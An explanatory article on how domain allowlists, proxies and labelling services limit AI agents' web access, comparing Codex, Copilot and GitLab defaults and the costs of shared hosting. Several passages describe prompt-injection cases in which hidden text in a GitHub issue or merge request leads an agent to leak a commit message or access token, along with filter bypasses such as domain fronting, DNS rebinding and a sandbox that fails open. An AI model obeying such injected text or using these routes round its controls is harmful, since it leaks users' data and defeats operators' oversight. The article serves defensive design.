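# Domain rules for AI agents' web access: the limits set by shared hosting, redirects and risky pages

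## How domain rules control an agent's web access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with tools that run commands, edit files, open web pages and call online services. Much of this work needs the web. A coding agent downloads the libraries a project depends on, and a research agent reads the pages it finds by searching. Web access also exposes the agent to hostile text and software and can let private data leak out, so the people who run agents often restrict which addresses an agent may contact, commonly with domain rules. A domain rule allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person, based only on the server name in the web address (such as docs.example.com) or the shorter name that one party registered (example.com).

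Domain rules are easy to write and review, and ordinary network software can enforce them. But a rule treats everything under a server name the same way, even though that name can host thousands of unrelated sites, redirect the agent elsewhere, or hold a harmless page next to a harmful one. How often this gives the wrong result for a page depends first on which part of the address the rule uses.

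### The parts of a web address

The address `https://docs.example.com:8443/guides/setup?lang=en` has five parts. The scheme, `https`, names the protocol, in this case encrypted web traffic. The host, `docs.example.com`, is the full name that determines which server to contact. The port, `8443`, identifies one service on that server; most addresses omit it, and the browser then assumes 443 for `https`. The path, `/guides/setup`, usually points to one page or function, and the query, `lang=en`, passes further values to the server.

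Host names are hierarchical, with the broadest part on the right. That part is the public suffix, an ending under which unrelated parties can obtain names. In `docs.example.com`, it is `com`. Other public suffixes are longer, such as `co.uk`, and a few belong to hosting services, such as `github.io`, where each customer's site has a separate name under the suffix. The registrable domain is the public suffix plus the label to its left, which here gives `example.com`. Whoever registers it can create `docs.example.com` or any other name beneath it without asking anyone. Programs find the registrable domain by consulting a shared list of public suffixes. They can't just keep the last two labels, because for `shop.example.co.uk` that would give `co.uk` and group together every company with a name under it.

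Browsers use a different unit, the origin, which combines the scheme, host and port. A script from one origin ordinarily cannot read pages from another. An origin is narrower than a host, since the HTTP and HTTPS versions of a site are separate origins, but it still doesn't include the path.

A domain rule checks only the `docs.example.com` part of the example address, or perhaps only `example.com`, and ignores the rest. It therefore treats two pages that differ only in path and query the same way.

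### What each filter can see of a request

Suppose the model asks its browsing tool to open that address. The tool is ordinary software and has the complete URL at this point, so a check built into it can use every part of the URL. The tool then looks up the host in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of host names, to get a numerical IP address. It connects to that IP address and sets up encryption with a protocol called TLS. The first TLS message normally includes the host name unencrypted, because one machine often serves many hosts and needs the name to select the right certificate. After both ends share keys, the tool sends the HTTP request, which contains a method such as GET (fetch) or POST (submit), the path, the query, some headers and sometimes a body. This request is encrypted, so no one in between can read it.

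A DNS filter acts when a program looks up a host name. It receives the name but not the port, path or content, and it can refuse to answer. A program that already has the IP address makes no lookup, so the filter can't block it. A server-name filter acts later, when the program opens a TLS connection. It reads the server name in the first TLS message, along with the IP address and port, and can cut the connection. It can't read the name if the client encrypts it, which a newer TLS extension allows.

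A proxy makes connections on the agent's behalf. To load an encrypted page, the agent's software requests a tunnel to a host and port, which the proxy allows or refuses. If it allows the tunnel, the proxy then relays data it cannot read, unless the operator has set up TLS interception so that the proxy can decrypt it. Docker describes such a proxy for its agent sandboxes, the isolated environments where an agent's commands run. The proxy checks the host in each request against the policy and blocks or connects the request without inspecting the content of the traffic. Docker warns that this filter may be bypassed by domain fronting, in which a request shows an allowed domain name but the traffic goes through that domain to another destination. Docker considers this weakness inherent in any HTTPS proxying.

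Domain rules are also vulnerable because whoever controls a host name decides which IP address it points to, and could point it at a machine inside the user's own network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, says that Codex's network proxy looks up a host's address before allowing it. If the lookup fails, times out or returns a non-public address, Codex blocks the request even when the host is on the allowlist. The owner of the name could still change the address between the check and the connection, a trick known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI calls its check best-effort and recommends controls at a lower network layer for anyone who expects hostile DNS.

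Filtering on the network covers more requests than filtering in the web-fetching tool, although the tool has the full URL and the network usually has only the host. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) illustrates this with an invoice agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform that needs only two services, one for vendors and one for payments. A document then contains an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library follows an unexpected URL. A check inside one piece of web-fetching code helps only when the call passes through that code, whereas a rule on the agent's outbound traffic applies whichever library made the call.

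### Lists, labels and wildcards

An allowlist permits requests only to listed destinations, while a blocklist permits requests to any destination not listed. A host that nobody has considered is therefore blocked under an allowlist even if it is harmless (a false block), and allowed under a blocklist even if it is harmful (a false allow). Since an attacker can register a new domain whenever the old one is blocked, a blocklist alone is weak protection against anyone who can choose the destination.

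Some operators prefer to write rules for domain labels instead of naming hosts. They buy or build a set of labels that gives each whole domain a category, such as "news" or "file sharing", or a risk rating. A rule might then allow news and block file sharing. This covers far more of the web than a hand-written list could, but it leaves the judgement to whoever assigns the labels, and the set of permitted hosts can change without any change to the rule.

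In practice, operators mix these. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says it allows expected destinations, blocks certain domains by name and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its sample configuration allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com` and denies `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Approval can come from a second agent, which reviews requests to leave the sandbox and can approve low-risk ones, or high-risk ones where the user has given enough authorization.

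The asterisk in `*.openai.com` is a wildcard, and its meaning varies between products. In the Codex proxy, an exact entry matches only the name listed, and separate wildcard forms cover either the subdomains alone or the subdomains and the parent domain. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, a plain domain entry covers that domain and all its subdomains.

| Entry in the list | Product | Covers example.com | Covers api.example.com |
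|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Codex network proxy | yes | no |
| `*.example.com` | Codex network proxy | no | yes |
| `**.example.com` | Codex network proxy | yes | yes |
| `example.com` | GitHub Copilot | yes | yes |

An operator who copies an exact entry from Codex to Copilot therefore widens it. This does little harm if one company runs all the subdomains, but a lot if each belongs to a different stranger. Imam advises starting with exact host names, so that a reviewer can see the intended boundary without interpreting a broad wildcard.

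### The rules in current products

In 2026 the main coding agents have different defaults. Codex is the strictest. When it runs in OpenAI's cloud, it has no internet access until the user turns it on for that environment, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The user then chooses an empty list, a preset called "Common dependencies", or all domains, and can add domains to either of the first two. The user can also limit the agent to HTTP methods meant for reading. The preset has about seventy entries. Many are package registries and Linux distributions, but it also includes `github.com`, `google.com`, `azure.com` and `microsoft.com`, which cover much more than library downloads. OpenAI says it offers a preset because finding the right domains might take some trial and error.

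OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a standard profile for a user's own machine that likewise turns off network access for the commands Codex runs. This blocks direct uploads, but it also blocks legitimate downloads, which then need additional access. The proxy that enforces domain rules is also off by default, and turning it on does not by itself grant network access. OpenAI warns that if a user turns the network on and leaves the proxy off, commands get unrestricted outbound access with no domain rules. With the proxy on, the user has to add allow rules before commands can reach any external destination, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

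Copilot's firewall and a recommended allowlist are on by default. The allowlist covers operating-system packages, container registries, the package registries of popular programming languages, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply browsers for an automation tool. Certain hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub are always open. Administrators of a repository (a project's store of code) may add entries unless the organisation forbids it. An entry can be a whole domain or, for finer control, a URL that fixes the scheme, host and path. When the firewall blocks something, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposal for a code change) with the address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps users spot false blocks.

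GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, inside the GitHub Actions environment where the agent runs. It does not cover MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data, or the setup steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and that customers should not consider it a comprehensive security solution.

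GitLab, a code-hosting platform, runs its agents' remote jobs ("flows") in a sandbox with an allowlist. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow can by default reach the customer's own GitLab instance, GitLab's workflow service and two names for the local machine. Customers can allow or deny more domains. They can use wildcards within a domain name but can't use a bare asterisk to allow the whole internet. An administrator can also choose a strict mode, in which projects can deny more domains but the system ignores any they add to the allowlist.

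GitLab also has a recommended list, but leaves it off by default. The list has well over a hundred entries, including `gist.github.com`, where any GitHub user can post text, and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage belonging to Amazon's cloud customers generally. GitLab warns that an attacker could use these destinations to carry data out. GitHub has a recommended list for much the same purpose, but judged it convenient enough to turn on by default. The two lists differ in content, so the companies aren't simply disagreeing about one list, but their choices suggest there is little consensus on what a safe starting point looks like.

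All three products exempt the setup phase from the domain rule. Codex's cloud setup scripts have full internet access and can use secrets, which the system removes before the agent starts. Copilot's firewall does not apply to its setup steps. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that its setup script runs outside the sandbox while the triggering user's access tokens are present. The exemption is sensible because a machine needs to download things during setup and a person normally wrote the script, but anyone who can edit that script can bypass the domain rule. GitLab recommends requiring approval for changes to the file that contains it.

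A rule can also fail to apply without anybody noticing. If GitLab's sandbox cannot start, the flow runs without it by default, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. The job can then reach anything its machine can reach. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. The setting's check is not fully reliable, because a project that supplies its own software image also supplies the program that the check looks for.

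In Foundry's version, the operator writes a list with a default of "deny", runs the agent in audit mode to observe its calls, and then switches to enforcement. Microsoft offers this only as a preview and does not intend it for production. Imam recommends testing one permitted call and one forbidden call, because a successful call alone does not show that the rules block anything.

### Bad material coming in, private data going out

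Operators use domain rules to prevent two harms, and a rule that works well against one can work badly against the other. The first is harmful content reaching the agent, either malware or indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in something the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The second is exfiltration, which is sending private data to a party who should not have it. A single web request can cause both, since it sends data to the server and brings back a response. Even a plain fetch sends the URL's path and query, either of which could contain private data.

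The operator has to ask whether everything on the host is fit for the agent to read, and who can receive or read what the agent sends there. A public documentation site that accepts no contributions might easily pass the first test, but its owner would still be a stranger whom nobody meant to trust with source code. Docker's advice to "Only allow domains you trust with your data" addresses the second risk. Docker also notes that an entry for `github.com` allows all content there, including content written by users, which agents could use as a channel for exfiltration.

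OpenAI's guide to the Codex cloud gives an example in which the two harms occur on different hosts. A user asks Codex to fix a problem described in a GitHub issue, and the issue contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to send the latest commit message to an outside server. An allowlist that contains GitHub but not the outside server lets the injection in but stops the leak. In favourable cases like this one, domain rules can contain an agent that an attacker has already fooled, which I think is a large part of why they are worth having.

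GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes a harder case, in which an attacker hides instructions in a merge request (a proposed code change) on a public project. The agent reads them while reviewing the change, picks up an access token from its environment and posts the token as a review comment, where the attacker can read it. The injection and the leak both pass through the GitLab instance, which the agent must reach to do its job, so a list of allowed hosts can't block the leak without also blocking legitimate comments. GitLab relies on other limits here, such as restricting which projects a remote flow may write to.

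GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist can use that service's network connections, so the agent can reach more than the list shows. An agent can also do some damage without using the network. OpenAI notes that it could tamper with a locally installed package, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox.

An operator can treat reading the web separately from general network access, as Codex does with its web search. By default, the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions from arbitrary live content, though users should still treat the results as untrusted.

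### Coarse rules and misread addresses

A domain rule may let a harmful page through because it covers a whole host rather than individual pages. If the host is on the allowlist, software that applies the rule correctly will allow every page there, including the harmful one. Blocking that page while allowing the others requires a check that uses more than the host.

A correct domain rule can still fail through faulty matching, when the program misreads which host a URL names and so checks one host but contacts another. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) records a flaw in browser-use, a software package for agents that operate a browser. The flaw let an address bypass the package's list of allowed domains in every version before 0.1.45, which fixed it. The advisory rates the flaw as medium in severity.

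A finer rule, such as a path rule, would not have fixed that flaw, because the program had the wrong host. The fix is to interpret the address once, in a standard way, and use the result for both the check and the connection. Imam's pair of test calls will expose a missing entry or a rule that is not in force, but a matching fault may appear only with unusual addresses that ordinary tests don't include. Granularity errors, by contrast, occur with well-formed addresses and correct software whenever a listed host contains something the operator would not have approved.

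## How well a domain label describes a single page

A domain rule treats every page under a domain name the same way. It can be right for every page if the pages are all harmless or all harmful. If the domain has both kinds, the operator has to choose between blocking the harmless pages and allowing the harmful ones.

### What one verdict for every page costs

Let p be the share of an agent's requests to a domain that are harmful, h the cost of a false allow and b the cost of a false block. If the operator allows the domain, only the harmful requests do damage, and the average cost per request is p·h. If the operator blocks it, only the harmless requests count as losses, and the average cost is (1 − p)·b. Allowing is cheaper when p·h is less than (1 − p)·b, which rearranges to

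p < b / (b + h)

The limit on harmful requests depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false allow to the harm from a false block. If a false allow is ten times as bad as a false block, the operator should allow the domain as long as fewer than 1 request in 11 is harmful. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit drops to 1 in 1,001. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of how to decide when different errors carry different penalties.

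Suppose an invented domain receives 1,000 requests, 2 of them harmful, with h = 1,000 and b = 1. The harmful share is 0.2%, about twice the limit, so blocking is the better verdict. But it stops 998 harmless requests to stop 2 harmful ones. The operator might instead be able to check each page. In this example, the check misses 10% of harmful pages and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. These rates are also invented, and real checks may do better or worse.

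| Policy | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the whole domain | 2 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Block the whole domain | 0 | 998 | 998 |
| Check each page | 0.2 on average | about 20 | about 220 |

Although the page check is far from perfect, it leads to much smaller losses than either verdict on the whole domain. The table leaves out the loss from running the check, but checking would still be better than blocking as long as each run added less than about three quarters of the loss from a false block. The check also needs the page's content, or at least its full URL, and a network filter usually has access to neither.

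On average, the check stops 1.8 harmful requests and about 20 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Most are false because harmful requests are so rare that even 2% of the harmless ones outnumber them. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, for the same reason, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins.

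How much the false alarms matter depends on what the software does after each one. If it skips the page, losing 20 pages in 1,000 does little harm. If it asks a person, that person sees about eleven false alarms for every real one and may stop reading them. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's internal red team, warns of this habituation among developers who have to keep approving an agent's actions.

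A domain rule works better than a page check on very clean domains and on fairly dirty ones, but worse in the wide range between them. Assuming the same losses and error rates, allowing everything is better if fewer than about 1 request in 45,000 is harmful, because the check's false alarms then do more harm than the check prevents. Blocking everything is better if more than about 1 in 100 is harmful, because the harmful pages the check misses then do too much harm.

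### When an attacker picks the page

p is the share of requests that are harmful, not the share of pages, so it depends on which pages agents open. The calculation treats it as a fixed property of the domain, as if harmful requests arrived at random. One bad page on a site with a million pages hardly matters if agents never open it, but someone may be able to steer them to it with a link or an instruction in a document. That person can also wait until the domain has a good label before putting the page up.

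Suppose the invented costs are the same, but only 1 in 10,000 past requests to a domain was harmful. The operator sensibly allows the domain, because the expected cost per 1,000 requests is 100 for allowing it and almost 1,000 for blocking it. An attacker then posts a harmful page there and gets 10 of the next 1,000 requests to land on it. Those ten requests cost 10,000, and the operator could not have predicted them from the domain's history.

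An operator who knew the true p and chose the verdict with the lower expected loss would lose at most b·h / (b + h) per request on average, slightly less than the loss from one false block. An operator who allows a domain based on an outdated p can lose up to h. A favourable label also adds to the danger because it makes the domain a more useful place to attack from.

An attacker who can test pages against a page check can rewrite them until one passes, so the 10% miss rate isn't fixed either. Vardanyan (2025) adds in *Building Browser Agents* that a classifier reads the same untrusted content as the agent, so an attacker can hide instructions meant for the classifier. Still, a page check examines what the attacker wrote, which may have been added after the domain was labelled.

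### How providers label domains

Much of the evidence behind a domain label comes from outside the domain's pages. ScoutDNS, a DNS filtering vendor, lists a domain's DNS records and their history, the network that hosts it, its registration date, its certificates, and reports of malware or phishing. It cautions that two names on the same certificate may have nothing else in common. Such evidence might expose a domain set up last week for fraud, but it can't distinguish between pages on an established site.

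*Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 labelling services, collecting labels for up to 4.4 million host names. Six of the services said they combined crawlers and machine learning with other sources, such as threat reports and human reviewers. Three relied on volunteers. When the researchers set up a blog on a new domain and requested a classification, three services visited it immediately, while at others a label change took several days. McAfee and FortiGuard had labels for about 94% of the host names, but OpenDNS, which depends on volunteers, had labels for 15%.

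The services could label a subdomain separately from its parent domain, but usually didn't. At OpenDNS, McAfee and FortiGuard, at least 97% of subdomains had the same label as their parent domain, and Vallina and colleagues concluded that the services passed the label down without considering the subdomain's own content. For example, every provider gave `tracking.eurosports.com`, a host used to track visitors, a label related to news, media or sport. A label that often fails to distinguish hosts with different functions is unlikely to distinguish individual pages.

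Labels can also become outdated. When the researchers rechecked 1,000 domains that each service had already labelled, McAfee had changed 15 of the labels and FortiGuard 10, mostly to add or remove a warning that the site was malicious. The services may have been slow to update their labels, or few of the sites may have changed. Most services also accepted requests to reclassify a site. An owner can use such a request to correct a mistake, but if nobody reviews it properly, the owner of a pornographic site could have it labelled as an ordinary video site.

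Language models now make it easy to label a site from a sample of its pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, used a model to choose each site's category from at most five randomly selected pages. This is a reasonable way to find a site's main purpose, but it would usually miss rare harmful pages. If 2 pages in every 1,000 were harmful, a random sample of five would include one only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take a sample of about 1,500.

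### How far the labels agree

No master list of correct labels exists, so researchers mostly measure how far services agree. Vallina and colleagues compared six services using normalised mutual information, a score that is 1 when one service's label fully determines the other's, whatever the wording, and 0 when the two are unrelated. The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. The highest was between Forcepoint and VirusTotal, which at the time republished Forcepoint's labels. Two services can score low without either being wrong, since one might label a site by its subject and the other by its security risk. But if an operator switches provider, the same written rule may permit quite a different set of sites.

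People also disagree about labels. Two researchers labelled each of 200 host names, and they disagreed on 35.5% of them. The team's final label matched the OpenDNS label in 71% of cases. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the team deliberately included 50 host names on which OpenDNS and McAfee disagreed, though it also included 50 on which the two services agreed and left out sensitive categories such as malware.

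Labeling accuracy depends heavily on the category. FortiGuard gave a suitable label to 98.8% of 3,519 known adult and gambling sites, but to only 7.7% of 24,825 known advertising and tracking domains. A single accuracy figure for a service would hide that difference, so an operator needs the figure for the category the rule relies on.

More recent studies have tested language models on the same task. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used a model to label 4,266 domains by their content and by how they earn revenue, and one author independently coded domains for comparison. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2026, revised from a 2025 version) tested five openly available models that could run on a single graphics card. The models classified sites first from the URL alone, then with the option of visiting the site.

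On the easiest task, telling government sites from others in a set of 3,166, all five models were right at least 92% of the time from the URL and at least 95% with visits. Sorting 3,785 sites into 13 categories was harder. Bozzolan and colleagues scored each model on this task by dividing the number of labels it shared with the reference by the number that either had assigned. The best model scored at most 0.59 from the URL and 0.71 with visits, and the other four scored between 0.56 and 0.64 with visits. Part of the shortfall comes from the reference labels. When the researchers relabelled 150 of these sites by hand, their labels matched the reference exactly for only 57%.

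Two of the models then classified the 10,000 most popular websites as adult or not. They agreed on about 98.5% of the sites, and a manual check of 200 sites on which they agreed found one error. But most popular sites are plainly not adult sites, so easy cases dominate the total. An operator who wanted to block adult sites would care mainly about the 633 sites that at least one model flagged, and both models flagged only 482 of those, or 76%.

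All these figures describe how well a label fits a whole site. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, for example, labels a domain by its primary activity. A service could label every domain correctly in this way and still give the operator no estimate of p, because "news" is still the correct label for a news site with one harmful page.

### The case for domain rules

One good reason to use domain rules anyway is that they pool evidence. Agents often open pages that nobody has assessed, and when a new page has no record, its domain's record is a natural substitute. In the invented example, the limit for allowing a domain was 1 harmful request in 1,001. To be 95% confident that the true share is below that, an operator would need to see about 3,000 consecutive harmless requests. A busy domain can receive that many requests, but few single pages ever will.

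The inference works only if the next page resembles the previous 3,000. That is plausible if one company writes everything on the domain, but much less so if strangers can post there. The domain also needs a record. In the 2020 data, Bitdefender had labels for 93% of the thousand most popular domains but only 27% of those ranked below the first million. Pooling records by domain helps least with obscure domains, whose individual pages are also least likely to have a record.

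Domain rules are also predictable, and people can inspect them. Vardanyan argues that ordinary code should make the safety decisions because a language model can't reliably tell its user's commands from instructions on a web page. He founded a company that makes browser agents and reports experience from running one, not a controlled comparison, but his argument doesn't depend much on that data. A fixed list produces the same decision however persuasive the page is. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the list on a separate machine, where a compromised agent can't rewrite it, and the gateway there also performs an audit step. The default list of permitted URLs is empty, so an ordinary user's agent can't fetch anything until somebody adds an entry.

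Domain rules work best with a list of named hosts. A category rule depends on labels, and the labelling services in a 2020 study often disclosed little about their methods. Nearly all the services that published a list of categories also used some that weren't on it. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the labels. Bozzolan and colleagues found that most services offered no free automated access in 2026, and estimated that labelling 10,000 sites within the free limits of Cloudflare's threat intelligence service would take about eight years.

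Other kinds of rules can be as predictable as domain rules. The gateway in *aiAuthZ*, for example, can apply fixed rules to URLs, message recipients and the amount of data an agent writes. Predictability is a reason to enforce rules in code, but the operator still has to decide how fine-grained those rules should be.

The most convincing reason is that a deceived agent can't send data to a server outside the allowlist, as OpenAI's GitHub example illustrated. Vardanyan would apply this strictly, so that an agent entering customer records from one system into Salesforce could reach only those two services. NVIDIA treats limits on outgoing connections as mandatory, partly because they also keep an attacker without a further exploit from gaining remote control of the machine.

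A domain limit is only as safe as the hosts it allows. In GitLab's example, an agent posts an access token in a review comment, which requires no outside server. Permission to reach a service also doesn't determine what the agent should do there. *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox design for browser agents, lets the operator write separate policies for separate actions on one domain. In its Amazon example, one policy covers only viewing the shopping cart. NVIDIA wants a person to approve every connection that would otherwise break the rules. It considers it inadequate to approve once and let the agent repeat the action, which is much like approving a domain because one page on it looked fine.

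A strict list of allowed domains barely restricts an agent that needs only two services, but it severely restricts one that researches unfamiliar questions, because any useful page might be on a domain that nobody thought to list. Vardanyan recommends replacing a general agent with several specialised ones, each with its own short list. This makes strict lists practical but gives up some of what people want a general agent for.

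In the cost model, a limit on outgoing connections lowers h, the damage that a harmful page can do once the agent has read it. If the limit cut h from 1,000 to 100 in the invented example, allowing the mixed domain would cost 200 and blocking it would still cost 998, so allowing it would become the better verdict. The page check would cost less than either, at about 40. An operator who strictly limits where the agent can send data may therefore be able to use a looser list for what it reads, provided that the system can enforce the two lists separately and that reading a page doesn't itself send data out in the URL.

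## Many sites under one host

Limiting where an agent can send data works only if the operator trusts everyone who can receive data at the permitted hosts. That may be many people, because code repositories, cloud services and website builders put thousands of customers behind a few hostnames. Each customer is a tenant, an independent party with content or an account on a shared service. A rule can treat two tenants differently only if it checks the part of the request that differs between them.

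### Where tenants differ

Many websites share an IP address, since one server can hold thousands of them. Any domain rule can separate such sites because their names differ, but a firewall rule based only on the IP address can't.

Other tenants each get a subdomain of the hosting company's domain. GitHub's website hosting service puts one customer at `alice.github.io` and another at `bob.github.io`, and cloud storage and app hosting often work the same way. An exact-host rule separates these tenants, but a wildcard such as `*.github.io` covers all of them.

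Tenants can also share one host and differ only in the path. GitHub's code repositories have addresses like `github.com/alice` and `github.com/bob`, and many document services and website builders use similar addresses. An exact-host rule treats all these tenants as one. A path rule can separate them if it runs in software that has access to the full URL.

On many API hosts (servers that programs contact to use a service), every customer sends requests to the same URL, and the service identifies the account from a key or other credential in the request. Two uploads to the same URL can therefore end up in accounts that belong to different people. A URL rule can't distinguish them, so the operator has to control the credential.

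### Four addresses and four rules

Suppose an operator keeps a manual with an invented hosting company, `sitehost.example`. The agent may come across four pages, all at the same IP address:

- A is `pages.sitehost.example/ours/manual`, the operator's own manual, which is harmless.
- B is `pages.sitehost.example/stranger/manual`, a stranger's page with hidden instructions for agents.
- C is `stranger.sitehost.example/`, another harmful site by the same stranger.
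- D is `bakery.example/`, the harmless site of an unrelated bakery.

The operator could write a rule that allows only A or one that blocks only B. The table shows the effect of each rule at four levels of detail.

| Only rule in force | Pages allowed | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the IP address | A, B, C, D | B, C | none |
| Allow `*.sitehost.example` | A, B, C | B, C | D |
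| Allow `pages.sitehost.example` | A, B | B | D |
| Allow `pages.sitehost.example/ours/` | A | none | D |
| Block the IP address | none | none | A, D |
| Block `*.sitehost.example` | D | none | A |
| Block `pages.sitehost.example` | C, D | C | A |
| Block `pages.sitehost.example/stranger/` | A, C, D | C | none |

On the allowlist, only the path rule blocks both harmful pages. It also blocks the bakery, but the operator can fix that by adding `bakery.example`, which allows no one else's pages. On the blocklist, the path rule leaves the manual available but doesn't block the stranger's other site. The operator could block that site too, but the stranger can keep opening new ones. A narrow rule is therefore much more useful on an allowlist than on a blocklist.

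If the service told tenants apart by key, even the path rule would fail, because the operator's upload and the stranger's upload would have the same address and every rule in the table would treat them identically.

### How the Public Suffix List marks the boundaries

Programs use the Public Suffix List to work out registrable domains and to find the boundaries between tenants' subdomains. Mozilla volunteers maintain this shared list, with submissions from the registries that run domain endings.

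Browser makers needed the list because of cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and gets back on later visits. Browsers used to stop sites from setting a cookie for a whole domain ending only if the ending had no dot, such as `com`. A site could therefore set a cookie for `co.uk`, and the browser would send it to every site registered under that ending. No formula could identify all such endings, because each registry decides where people can register names.

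The list has two parts. The ICANN part, named after the organisation that coordinates domain names, covers the endings that registries offer. The PRIVATE part covers domains whose owners give subdomains to parties that don't trust each other, as Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses* explains. An entry in the PRIVATE part makes each tenant's subdomain a registrable domain. For instance, because `github.io` is a public suffix, software that uses the list treats `alice.github.io` and `bob.github.io` as separate sites.

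A hosting company has to request this treatment by submitting a change through GitHub. If the company behind `sitehost.example` never does, software that relies on the list will treat `sitehost.example` as the registrable domain of all its tenants. A rule on the registrable domain then covers every tenant, and a labelling service that works at that level gives the stranger's site the same label as the operator's manual. A page on one tenant's site can also set cookies that the browser sends to the others, which matters for an agent that browses while logged in. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, adds that without the list to guide it, a certificate authority is more likely to issue a wildcard certificate that covers many unrelated parties.

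An out-of-date copy of the list has the same effect as a missing entry. The list's maintainers warn developers against building a fixed copy into software that never checks for updates. SSAC, ICANN's security advisory committee, praises the volunteers but notes that they have no formal duty to do the work, even though security controls now depend on it. The committee calls the list a compromise between convenience and accuracy, and finds no broadly consistent way of applying it.

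Some network firewalls use the list to check the wildcards that operators write, refusing `*.github.io` but permitting `*.github.com`. The list's website describes `*.github.com` as safe. GitHub does control every host below `github.com`, but one of them, `gist.github.com`, publishes users' text. The list records who controls a name, but someone else may write the pages there.

To be safe, a firewall also has to refuse any wildcard that has a public suffix at any level beneath it. If `apps.sitehost.example` is on the public suffix list but `sitehost.example` isn't, a check that looks only at `sitehost.example` could accept `*.sitehost.example`, which would cover every tenant under `apps`.

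An operator who treats each tenant as a separate domain can no longer use the hosting company's long record as evidence about a new customer's site, which will usually have no record of its own. Separate treatment is still the better starting point, because the company's record is weak evidence about a customer who has just joined.

### What happens to the neighbours

Most of the evidence on accidentally blocking sites that share a host with the intended target comes from attempts by governments and courts to block people's access to illegal material. An operator's firewall would have the same effect on an agent, because the error arises from the sites sharing an address.

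In *Web Sites Sharing IP Addresses*, Edelman looked up the default site of every active .com, .net and .org domain in December 2002, about 20.1 million. He found that 87.3% shared an IP address with at least one other site, and 69.8% were on a server with at least 50 sites. Some of the sharing was trivial, since one address held 970,412 copies of the same "under construction" page. But in a sample of the servers that held real sites or forwarded visitors to them, he typically found a wide mix of content with no common theme. He also pointed out that the people who choose what to block usually can't find out which other sites share a given address.

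Pennsylvania was already running into this problem under a 2002 state law that let prosecutors require internet providers to block child sexual abuse material. The attorney general's office sent providers about 470 informal notices, and their effects came out in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, a lawsuit decided by a federal judge (DuBois, 2004). Just eleven of the notices led providers to block roughly 1,190,000 innocent sites, a figure the judge treated as approximate because the database behind it gave only a rough picture of address sharing.

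One of those sites belonged to a rural community centre and shared an IP address with at least 15,574 other sites. Nobody had told its webmaster, Laura Blain, about the block, and she spent days looking for a technical fault before her internet provider found the block. An agent's operator could also mistake a block for a fault, because a blocked page can look much like a broken one to the agent.

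A summary of the case by Stanford CIS (2004), a centre at Stanford's law school, attributes the loss of over a million sites to IP blocking. A domain rule would have blocked many of the same sites. At least 342,080 of them were hosted together under `digilander.libero.it`, so a block on that name would have blocked them all. About 331,066 more were listed by `da.ru`, which gave its customers subdomains, so a block on one customer's exact host would have spared the rest. These two services account for more than half of the total.

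Verizon's response to another notice shows the limits of a domain rule more directly. It blocked a host name belonging to Terra.es, a Spanish hosting service whose customers had pages on different paths, which made the pages of more than 500,000 customers unreachable. The judge did not include them in the 1,190,000. Filtering by full URL would have avoided both problems, but no provider could do it across its network at the time, and the judge found the law unconstitutional. This filtering is easier for an agent's operator than it was for those providers, because the agent's browsing tool already has the full URL.

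The same error still happens on a large scale. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked IP addresses during football matches to stop pirate streams. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compared connections from Spain and Germany between January and June 2026. OONI counted an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts within an hour from a Spanish network failed while the address was reachable from Germany, or if a Spanish provider had substituted a false certificate. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains pointed to the blocked addresses.

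OONI found 554,507 affected domains, or about one in 17. In a single hour, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses could affect more than 400,000 domains. The sites included Amnesty International branches and the Australian Senate. Some of these domains had other addresses, so they may have stayed reachable. For blocks before 4 May 2026, OONI relied on its earliest domain lookups, which it made after the blocks, so those matches are estimates.

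The damage depended far more on who shared an address than on how many addresses the providers blocked:

| Network | Affected domains | Blocked IP addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's main network | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon's main network | 11,647 | 4,286 | 2.7 |

One blocked address at Squarespace, a website builder, affected more domains than thousands of blocked addresses at Amazon. So an operator can't estimate the damage from an IP blocklist by counting its entries.

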